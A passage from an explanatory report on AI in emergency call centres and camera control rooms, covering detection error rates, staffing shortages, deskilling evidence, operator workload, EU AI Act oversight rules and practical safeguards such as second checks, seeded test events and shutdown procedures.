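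OPCD reviewed every call that the AI handled in its first three months and found no false positives or false negatives. If there were about 3,500 such calls, the true error rate could still have been as high as one in 1,200 (the 95% upper limit), or about 12 mistakes a year. The reviewers worked for OPCD, which told IBTimes UK that all the calls were "processed properly" but did not define the phrase. A review of recordings would also miss anything a caller saw but did not mention.

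### Too few people to answer

Managers usually say they adopt AI because of staff shortages. OPCD's *Orleans Parish Communication District to be the First* (2023) cited a national staffing crisis when it announced the crash tool. In *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, Fasold added that centres can't fill all their posts even when they have the money, and he estimates that his own is about 40% short of full staffing. Norfolk had 16 vacancies among 83 posts in August 2026, although Summerlin says a typical shift has enough people.

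In Carbyne's *Landmark survey reveals 9-1-1 profession under unprecedented stress* (2023), 82% of centres reported being understaffed. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* reports a later survey of 1,379 staff, in which 74% reported open positions and 58% reported difficulty hiring. The survey questions may have differed, so these figures don't establish that staffing has improved. *ICYMI* (2025), from NENA, the association for 911 professionals, reports that burnout has overtaken staffing as the top concern. NENA ran the surveys with Carbyne, which sells products meant to relieve the shortages they describe.

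The staff shortage makes a mediocre AI system easier to justify, because some of its callers would otherwise be waiting for someone to answer. It also leaves centres little time for training, so those with the most reason to adopt AI may be the least able to protect their staff's skills.

### Whether experienced call-takers lose practice

Deskilling could happen if experienced call-takers lose practice or if beginners lose the easy calls they once learned from. Either loss would matter more if the calls left for people were also harder. No published study appears to have measured the effect of AI on call-takers' unaided skill in a 911 centre. The Swedish trial of a tool for ranking patients found no trend in dispatchers' unaided decisions, but it could not rule out a large decline.

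Whether experienced staff lose skills depends largely on which calls the software takes. WTKR reports that Norfolk's centre had handled more than 100,000 non-emergency calls and 130,000 calls to 911 in the year so far. If AI takes 40% of the non-emergency calls, call-takers lose about 40,000 calls about such things as storm shelters and lawns, but they still answer every 911 call. In New Orleans, the crash tool triaged about 39 of some 3,300 calls a day. Those calls were about accidents that responders already knew of, so staff seem unlikely to lose any skills as a result.

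Call-takers on a non-emergency line do practise one important skill, noticing when a call that sounds routine isn't. An experienced call-taker might realise that a complaint about a noisy neighbour is really about a man beating his girlfriend. When software makes that judgement and transfers the call, the call-taker who receives it no longer has to notice the problem.

Tools that help during an emergency call are more likely to erode skill, because they do part of the call-taker's task. Cora may be a mild case, because it saves dispatchers from looking up notes in a binder, and forgetting how to use the binder is a small loss. A prompt with the next question to ask would erode skill more if call-takers began to wait for it.

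The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. Because the centres then used the software only on some dates, the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

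| | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a relative drop of about a fifth. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

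The study can't prove that AI caused the fall. It had no comparison group of centres without the software, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The doctors may also have been busier, since the study included 74% more examinations in the second period. Even with AI, they found adenomas less often than they had unaided a few months earlier. Such software usually raises detection, so this suggests that the patients or workload had changed, although the same pattern could appear if doctors had begun to look less carefully.

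If AI caused the drop in detection, the doctors may have formed a habit of relying on it rather than lost their ability. Three months is a short time to lose a skill practised 2,000 times, but long enough to form such a habit. The study did not test whether detection recovered after the software was removed.

These results are most relevant to software that listens for a particular condition during a call, like the cardiac arrest detector in Copenhagen, because the call-taker and the software are also looking for the same thing at the same time. But call-takers get most of their information by asking questions, and the conversation stops if they don't ask. The study is much weaker evidence about software that handles routine calls entirely, because call-takers still handle the remaining calls themselves.

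Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested the manual and mental skills of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Call-taking is mostly mental work of this sort, such as working out where a lost caller must be. The researchers had no scores from before the pilots began using automation, so they could not measure how much skill each pilot had lost.

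### Beginners without easy calls

Trainees who answer many calls about parking and lost dogs learn to type while listening, get an exact address and interrupt without offending the caller. Mistakes on these calls seldom hurt anyone. If AI takes all of them, the first call a trainee handles alone may be a serious emergency, such as a stabbing.

AI does not take every simple call, however. If it took 40% of Norfolk's 100,000 non-emergency calls, staff would still answer 60,000, or roughly 900 for each filled post. Many calls to 911 are also trivial. Police1's *How AI call automation can ease the strain on 911 centers*, a promotional article, cites a federal report for its claim that non-emergencies can exceed 60% of all calls in some places. The problem would become serious only if AI took nearly every simple call, or if managers gave trainees none of those that remained.

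Staff turnover makes the problem more urgent than it would be in a stable profession. The same article cites annual turnover among dispatchers of 15% to over 30%. If people left at those rates regardless of how long they had worked there, then four years after a centre introduced AI, between 48% and 76% of its staff would have joined since its introduction. In practice, new recruits may be the most likely to leave, which would slow the change. Even so, a centre that evaluated its AI in the first year would be testing it mostly with people who had learned the job without it.

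A school experiment suggests how AI prompts during calls might affect trainees. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students maths practice with or without a chatbot. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. A call centre could similarly hide an assistant's suggestions until the trainee has asked a question of their own. The experiment has little bearing on trainees who get no prompts but handle fewer easy calls.

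Poor training also affects the software. In *Is your dispatch center ready for the next wave*, Cottrell and Hsiung warn that undertrained call-takers may put bad data into systems that the rest of the agency relies on. For example, if a trainee never asks whether the attacker is still in the house, even an accurate transcript will not contain the answer.

### Harder calls, and perhaps more of them

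By Norfolk's figures, 911 calls made up 57% of all calls before AI. Once AI takes 40% of the non-emergency calls, 911 calls make up 68% of those that reach staff. The average call that staff answer is therefore probably harder.

The effect on call-takers depends on how managers use the time saved. If they keep the same number of staff, each person handles as many emergencies as before and has more time between them. If they leave posts empty until everyone is taking as many calls as before, each person handles 21% more emergencies. The software could therefore relieve burnout or make it worse. Summerlin says that Norfolk's system will not replace staff, but a centre with vacancies can shrink without dismissing anyone if it fills posts more slowly.

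Ramos, a police chief in California, takes the division of labour further in *Governing AI in emergency communications*. He suggests that dispatchers could supervise AI as it handles routine tasks, and step in when a case is complex or dangerous. Bainbridge criticised a very similar arrangement in industrial plants, but here the supervisor would be joining a frightening conversation halfway through.

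### What software can give back

Centres also lose skill when experienced staff leave. In the 2023 survey, 74% of respondents said their centres suffered from burnout. If having fewer tedious calls keeps a good call-taker in the job for another five years, the centre could easily gain more skill than it loses to automation. There is little evidence yet that this happens. Terra Summers, a dispatcher in Craighead County, described the roughly 70 hours of work saved as substantial, but neither that figure nor the call counts from other centres show whether fewer people resign.

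Simulated calls could replace some of the lost practice. Jannene reports that Milwaukee's 911 centre trains and evaluates its call-takers with AI software called CommsCoach, using scenarios that trainers program in advance. According to Police1, 911 professionals expect simulation to replace long blocks of classroom teaching for new hires. Simulation may be most useful for events that are too rare to learn from real calls. Around 38% of respondents in 2023 felt ill-prepared for an active shooter, and routine calls such as noise complaints would not have prepared them. But trainees know that nobody will die in a simulation, so it may be better at teaching them which questions to ask than at teaching them to stay calm.

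Software can also review every call, while a supervisor who has time to hear only one in fifty will probably miss the afternoon when someone forgot to confirm an address three times. The value of these reviews depends on how well the software judges calls. Under a video about the Craighead County system, one commenter complained that AI already grading a worker's calls did not understand accents or upset callers. That is only one anonymous comment, but many 911 callers are upset, so such a flaw could affect many grades. If the grades are wrong, call-takers may learn to aim for good grades at the caller's expense.

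Simulators could also provide the missing measurement of deskilling. Centres could test call-takers on 20 simulated calls before introducing the AI and repeat the test every year with the AI switched off, while centres without AI did the same. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% in the share of emergencies that call-takers recognise would take about 55 call-takers in each group if each answer were independent, but more in practice because one person's answers tend to be similar. Many centres are too small to do this alone, but several could do it together.

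### When the software stops

The 2025 survey by NENA and Carbyne found that system outages were becoming more common in 911 centres. These outages can affect phones and dispatch computers as well as AI. There appears to be no detailed public account of an AI call-answering system failing during a busy shift.

An outage in London gives some idea of what staff would have to do if an AI system failed. In the early hours of New Year's Day 2017, the London Ambulance Service's dispatch computer failed for nearly five hours, and staff recorded calls with pen and paper, BBC News reported. The service said it trained its control room staff to work this way. The system was not AI, but staff still had to do by hand what a computer normally did. Without practice, they would have had to learn during the outage, on one of the busiest nights of the year.

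If the New Orleans tool failed, crash callers would join the queue as they did before 2023. A failure on a non-emergency line could be worse for a centre that had let its staff shrink. Suppose Norfolk's call-takers were busy 80% of the time while AI took 40% of the non-emergency calls. If the AI stopped and all calls were equally long, they would be busy 97% of the time, and a small surge would leave callers waiting. Staff could still answer 911 first, as they do now, so callers on the non-emergency line would wait longest, including anyone who had rung it by mistake about something serious.

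A centre could rehearse an outage by switching the AI off for one shift a month. Trainees would also get some easy calls, but callers to the non-emergency line would wait longer.

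## Oversight when cameras, calls and alerts outnumber people

An operator needs time to judge an alert, and a control room can work out in advance whether its operators will have enough. The number on duty must be at least

alerts per hour × minutes per check / 60.

If 40 alerts arrive in a peak hour and each takes two minutes to check, operators have 80 minutes of work to do in 60 minutes. That requires 1.33 operators, so the room needs two.

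With only one operator for 40 alerts an hour, there are three options. The operator can shorten each check to 90 seconds, which fills the hour and leaves no time to phone the platform staff or look at another camera. The operator can keep taking two minutes and let a backlog grow. Ten alerts will be waiting after one hour and 20 after two, so an alert that arrives then will wait 40 minutes. Or a manager can raise the threshold until no more than 30 alerts an hour arrive, and accept more missed emergencies. In the earlier example, cutting false alerts from 100 a day to 10 raised missed emergencies from one a day to four.

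A backlog of alerts is easy to notice. Mistakes are harder to find when operators rush their checks, because every alert still appears in the log as dealt with, or when the alert threshold is raised, because the system keeps no record of the people it misses.

Even two operators may be too few, because alerts tend to bunch. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 1.6 minutes with two operators and 13 seconds with three. Extra staff are expensive because a control room runs round the clock. Nonsan employs 20 operators to keep about five on duty, so adding one person to every shift would mean hiring four.

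### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design systems that it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

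Under a separate article, organisations that use the systems, which the Act calls deployers, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article limits how many alerts or cameras one person may oversee. But a deployer that gave one operator 80 minutes of work an hour would find it hard to argue that the operator had the necessary support.

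The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other characteristics with a database. The deployer may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act's reason, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person.

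The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A country could therefore exempt its police, although police made the known wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches. Detroit's rules, by contrast, require two examiners and a supervisor to approve a lead. The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack.

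None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's high-risk list, which include biometric identification and emergency calls. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new date is fixed, even if the technical standards suppliers are waiting for arrive late.

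Many systems will have longer to comply. A system already in use when the oversight rules take effect has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city that installs call-sorting software in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before the rules apply to it. A system built for private companies might never have to comply if its design does not change significantly.

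### Which calls and cameras the Act covers

The high-risk list includes software that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, dispatches responders or sets their priority. The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes the example of an assistant that listens to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency, much like Copenhagen's cardiac arrest software. A tool for ranking waiting patients, like the one in Sweden, should count too. If such software is also a medical device, the duties for it may not start until August 2028.

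Software that transcribes a call and picks out keywords is not high-risk, according to the same examples. But a dispatcher who sees "not breathing" highlighted in a transcript may react much as they would to an alert.

On the Commission's reading of the Act, camera software that detects behaviour mostly falls outside the list. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* examples place systems that detect weapons, gunshots or unusual movements, such as running, raised arms or a fighting stance, outside the policing category. They also place software that predicts overcrowding outside the part of that category that covers potential crime victims.

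Such a system could still fall into the emergency category, but according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), software that warns of an emergency without a call does so only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to send responders. The table applies these documents to systems like those in the earlier cases.

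| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest | Yes |
| Software that only transcribes emergency calls | No |
| Camera software that tells an operator someone has fallen | Probably not |
| The same software, if its purpose is to decide where ambulances go | Yes |
| Gun detection that alerts school staff | Probably not |
| Facial recognition that compares crime footage with a police database | Yes |

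The label on an alert could also affect whether the oversight rules apply. The draft treats software that infers emotions from posture or movement as biometric, and emotion recognition is on the high-risk list. The rules might therefore cover a camera that reports "angry man" but not one that reports "raised arms" from the same picture.

It makes some sense to regulate a system that determines where ambulances go more strictly than one that alerts an operator to check a camera. But people can misjudge the output of either, and a camera operator may have only the picture to go on, whereas a dispatcher can question the caller. The classification also depends on the purpose the supplier states. In Chicago, a police order made gunshot alerts trigger immediate dispatches, but a supplier could describe the same product as only informing the police.

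A supplier can't avoid the high-risk category simply by adding a human check. According to the European Commission, human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. But it can help show that the software does only a narrow or preparatory task, which the EU AI Act may exempt.

The Commission published the draft for consultation in May 2026 and doesn't appear to have issued a final version. The guidelines are not binding, and Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Camera operators have some protection in the meantime, because the Act's article on AI literacy also covers systems that are not high-risk. The 2026 amendment weakened that article, so employers no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough and only have to take measures to support that understanding.

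### Requiring oversight that people may be unable to provide

Critics object that laws like this require human oversight without evidence that people can provide it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that people are largely unable to do what such policies expect of them. As a result, he argued, the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility when a flawed system does harm. Green wanted agencies to provide evidence that their planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

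In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) raise a similar concern about the Act's rule on automation bias, the only psychological bias it names. The rule applies to suppliers, who control the interface and the instructions. But research also attributes the bias to workload, training and working conditions, which the employer mostly controls. Laux and Ruschemeier think the employer's duties should cover these causes, though the Act doesn't say so explicitly.

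They also see a considerable risk that suppliers will treat the rule as a duty to inform and do little more than mention automation bias in the manual. That would probably achieve very little, since instructions did not prevent the bias in the research Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed.

A regulator would struggle to prove a breach, because awareness is a state of mind and a single wrong decision rarely shows that automation bias caused it. The principal at Kenwood may have trusted the alert too much, or she may have doubted it and called anyway. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could, for example, check the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. Time stamps would reveal that an operator had closed 40 alerts in ten minutes, but not whether a five-second look at a clear picture of an umbrella was careless.

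The rule also addresses only overreliance on machine outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias could lead people to discount correct outputs, which was already the main problem in Copenhagen. Article 14 does not mention deskilling. The European Parliament warned in an earlier opinion that people working with such systems "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills", but the Act's final recitals do not repeat the warning.

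A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, argues that overreliance will get worse as systems improve, because people trust an accurate system more and are less likely to notice when it fails. This is plausible, but the better system may still be safer overall. Suppose one detector misses 10 emergencies in 100 and an attentive operator finds half of those, which leaves five. A better detector misses two, and a complacent operator finds a tenth of them, which leaves 1.8. Weak oversight does more harm when the better detector breaks down for a night and the operator is no longer used to looking for emergencies.

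One reply to the critics is that the Act requires oversight to be effective. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning nobody heeds should therefore not meet that requirement, and they want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Another reply is that oversight was never supposed to be the only safeguard. Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after a supplier has met the Act's other requirements, and the practitioners quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* also say that oversight is not a catch-all.

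Corrêa (2025), in *Better Together*, identifies another purpose of oversight, which is to make particular people accountable. This is a good reason to have an overseer even if that person misses some errors, but it works only if they have the time and authority to act. Holding an operator responsible for alerts that nobody could have checked in the time available would be an example of what Green criticises.

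The evidence on human checks is also more mixed than the strongest form of the objection implies. In Baltimore County, three people rejected a false gun alert within two minutes. People can often judge a clear picture if they have time to look at it. They are much worse at noticing an emergency that triggered no alert, and a legal duty to monitor the system won't change that. Green seems right to demand evidence, and most control rooms could collect some of it themselves.

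### Seven measures and what they cost

The measures below address different errors, and few have direct evidence from control rooms.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Evidence that it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload ceiling | Rushed checks | Indirect | More staff or more misses |
| Independent second check | Wrong alerts that people follow | Indirect | Delay |
| Cancellation to every recipient | Action on a rejected alert | One incident | More messages |
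| Seeded test events | Unknown miss rate | Good for measurement, weak for vigilance | Staging the events |
| Sampling without alerts | Misses by the software | Good for measurement | Hours of viewing or listening |
| Unaided practice | Deskilling | Plausible but untested | Staff time |
| Power to switch off | A system that has failed | Little | Lost detection |

A **workload ceiling** limits the number of alerts one operator may receive in an hour. If each check takes two minutes, an operator can check at most 30 alerts an hour, and a ceiling of 24 would leave 12 minutes for everything else. Laux and Ruschemeier list workload among the causes of automation bias, and in the early flight-simulation experiments people became complacent only when they had other tasks. There seems to be no published trial of a workload ceiling in a control room.

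The ceiling should apply to alerts rather than cameras, because a camera in a car park and one in a busy station create very different amounts of work. It also needs a rule for what happens when a 25th alert arrives, or managers may exceed the ceiling as routinely as South Korean centres exceed their guideline on cameras. A centre could send surplus alerts to a supervisor or a neighbouring control room. Raising the alert threshold would also keep the number of alerts under the ceiling, but the centre would miss more emergencies.

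### When two people should have to agree

An **independent second check** helps most when acting on a wrong alert would be dangerous. In the earlier example, an operator confirmed 95% of the 9 real alerts a day and rejected 90% of the 100 false ones. Suppose a second person is equally accurate and makes mistakes independently of the first.

| Who must confirm an alert | Real alerts passed on | False alerts passed on | Share that are real |
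|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |
| Both people | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |
| Either person | 9.0 | 19 | 32% |

Requiring both people to agree removes nine of the ten remaining false alerts but also rejects another real alert about every two days. That is a sensible rule for sending armed officers. For a possible collapse, it would be better to let either person send help, because a wasted journey does less harm than leaving someone on the ground.

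The benefit of a second check depends on the second checker not knowing what the first decided, as the face-matching experiment by Howard and colleagues suggested. If a centre saves time by sending the second checker only the alerts that the first has confirmed, the second checker always knows the first answer. Mixing in some rejected alerts would solve this and also catch a few real emergencies that the first checker dismissed.

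The same blurred picture may still mislead both people, so the true figures would be worse than those in the table. The delay also makes this measure unsuitable for cardiac arrest.

Everyone who received an alert should also receive its cancellation, but the missed message at Kenwood shows that sending one is not enough. The cancellation could replace the original alert on every phone, so nobody could open the alert without seeing that it was cancelled. It should also reach the police dispatch system, so a dispatcher could see it before sending a car.

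This would add little work beyond the extra messages. At 12 alerts a day, someone who receives every alert and every cancellation gets 24 messages, nearly all about false alarms. Sending alerts to fewer people would help more. A mistaken cancellation would also reach everyone, so people at the scene need a quick way to dispute it with the reviewers.

### Testing whether people and software miss emergencies

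**Seeded test events** are staged or recorded emergencies that a centre introduces without telling the people on duty. An actor who collapses in front of a camera tests the detector and the operator together. A false alert tests whether the operator rejects it, and an event whose alert has been deliberately withheld tests whether operators are still watching the footage. Inserted images did not clearly improve vigilance in the experiment with industrial footage, but tests can still measure performance.

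A perfect result is less reassuring than it sounds. If a control room really missed 5% of emergencies, the chance that it would catch 60 in a row is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. More generally, after *n* tests without a miss, the highest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Tests without a miss | True miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
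| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

In the worked example, with ten emergencies a day, a miss rate of 4.9% would mean nearly 180 missed emergencies a year. One miss in the 60 tests would raise the upper limit to almost 8%. Sixty tests can therefore identify a control room that misses a third of emergencies, but they can't distinguish a good one from an excellent one. They also provide very little information about individual operators, because if 20 operators share the tests, each gets only three.

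The calculation assumes that test events are as hard to detect as real ones. An actor who falls in the middle of the picture is probably easier to spot than someone slumped behind a ticket machine. Five tests a month would give 60 a year and take a modest amount of staff time, but someone must be ready to stop each test before responders set out. This is essential for gun alerts, for which recorded footage is also safer than a person carrying a replica.

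**Sampling footage that raised no alert** can find real emergencies the software missed, but random sampling is very slow. In the worked example, about 99,900 scenes a day raise no alert, and one of them contains an emergency. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each scene would need about 830 hours on average to find one, even if they never overlooked an emergency. Random samples like those Seoul could use to test its software are therefore better suited to frequent events, such as fights outside bars, than to rare ones.

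To find rare events that the software missed, a city could begin with ambulance and police records. If crews treated 20 people who had collapsed in view of a camera, staff could check whether the software had raised an alert for each one. Researchers in Copenhagen similarly compared calls with the national cardiac arrest registry. This method misses anyone who recovered and went home without help, so checking a small random sample of footage is still worthwhile. Both methods intrude on privacy because staff watch footage of people who had given nobody a reason to look.

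Calls are easier to sample. If Norfolk's software handles 40,000 non-emergency calls a year, staff could listen to 2,000 of them in about 100 hours, at three minutes each. Even if they found no missed emergencies, the true rate could still be 0.15%, or about 60 calls a year. Reviewers could find more missed emergencies by concentrating on callers who hung up early or called 911 soon afterwards.

### Practice without alerts, and turning the system off

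**Regular practice without the software** might keep camera operators and dispatchers able to work unaided. The closest evidence of skill loss comes from other work, such as colonoscopy and flying. Nobody appears to have tested whether practice prevents skill loss in call-takers or camera operators, or how much practice they need.

An hour of practice a week would take 2.5% of a 40-hour week, so a centre with 20 operators would give up half a post. Practising on live cameras with the alerts off would also put the public at risk, because the operator might miss someone collapsing. Recorded footage avoids this risk and lets a supervisor tell the operator what they missed, which seldom happens in ordinary work. But an operator can't phone the platform staff about a recording, so the practice covers only part of the job.

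Another possibility is to delay each alert by 30 seconds and show it only if the operator has reported nothing by then. Operators get real practice, and the centre gets a continuous measure of what they notice for themselves. That delay would be acceptable for a growing crowd but hard to justify for a person in the river under a Seoul bridge.

Article 14 already provides the **power to switch the system off**. It requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state". For software that answers calls, a safe state has to mean that callers reach a person. A camera room may have no safe state, because if an operator with 1,200 cameras turns off the alerts, almost all of those cameras are unwatched. Few people would make that decision alone at night.

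Turning off one type of alert or one faulty camera is easier than shutting down the whole system. An operator could also stop alerts from launching drones while still receiving them. Managers could decide beforehand what should trigger a shutdown, such as more false alerts than staff can check or two missed test events in a week. With such a rule, the person on duty could shut the system down without defying the employer who bought it.

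Stopping the software also requires people who can take over its work. A centre that has cut its staff to match what the software handles may have too few people left to turn it off safely.
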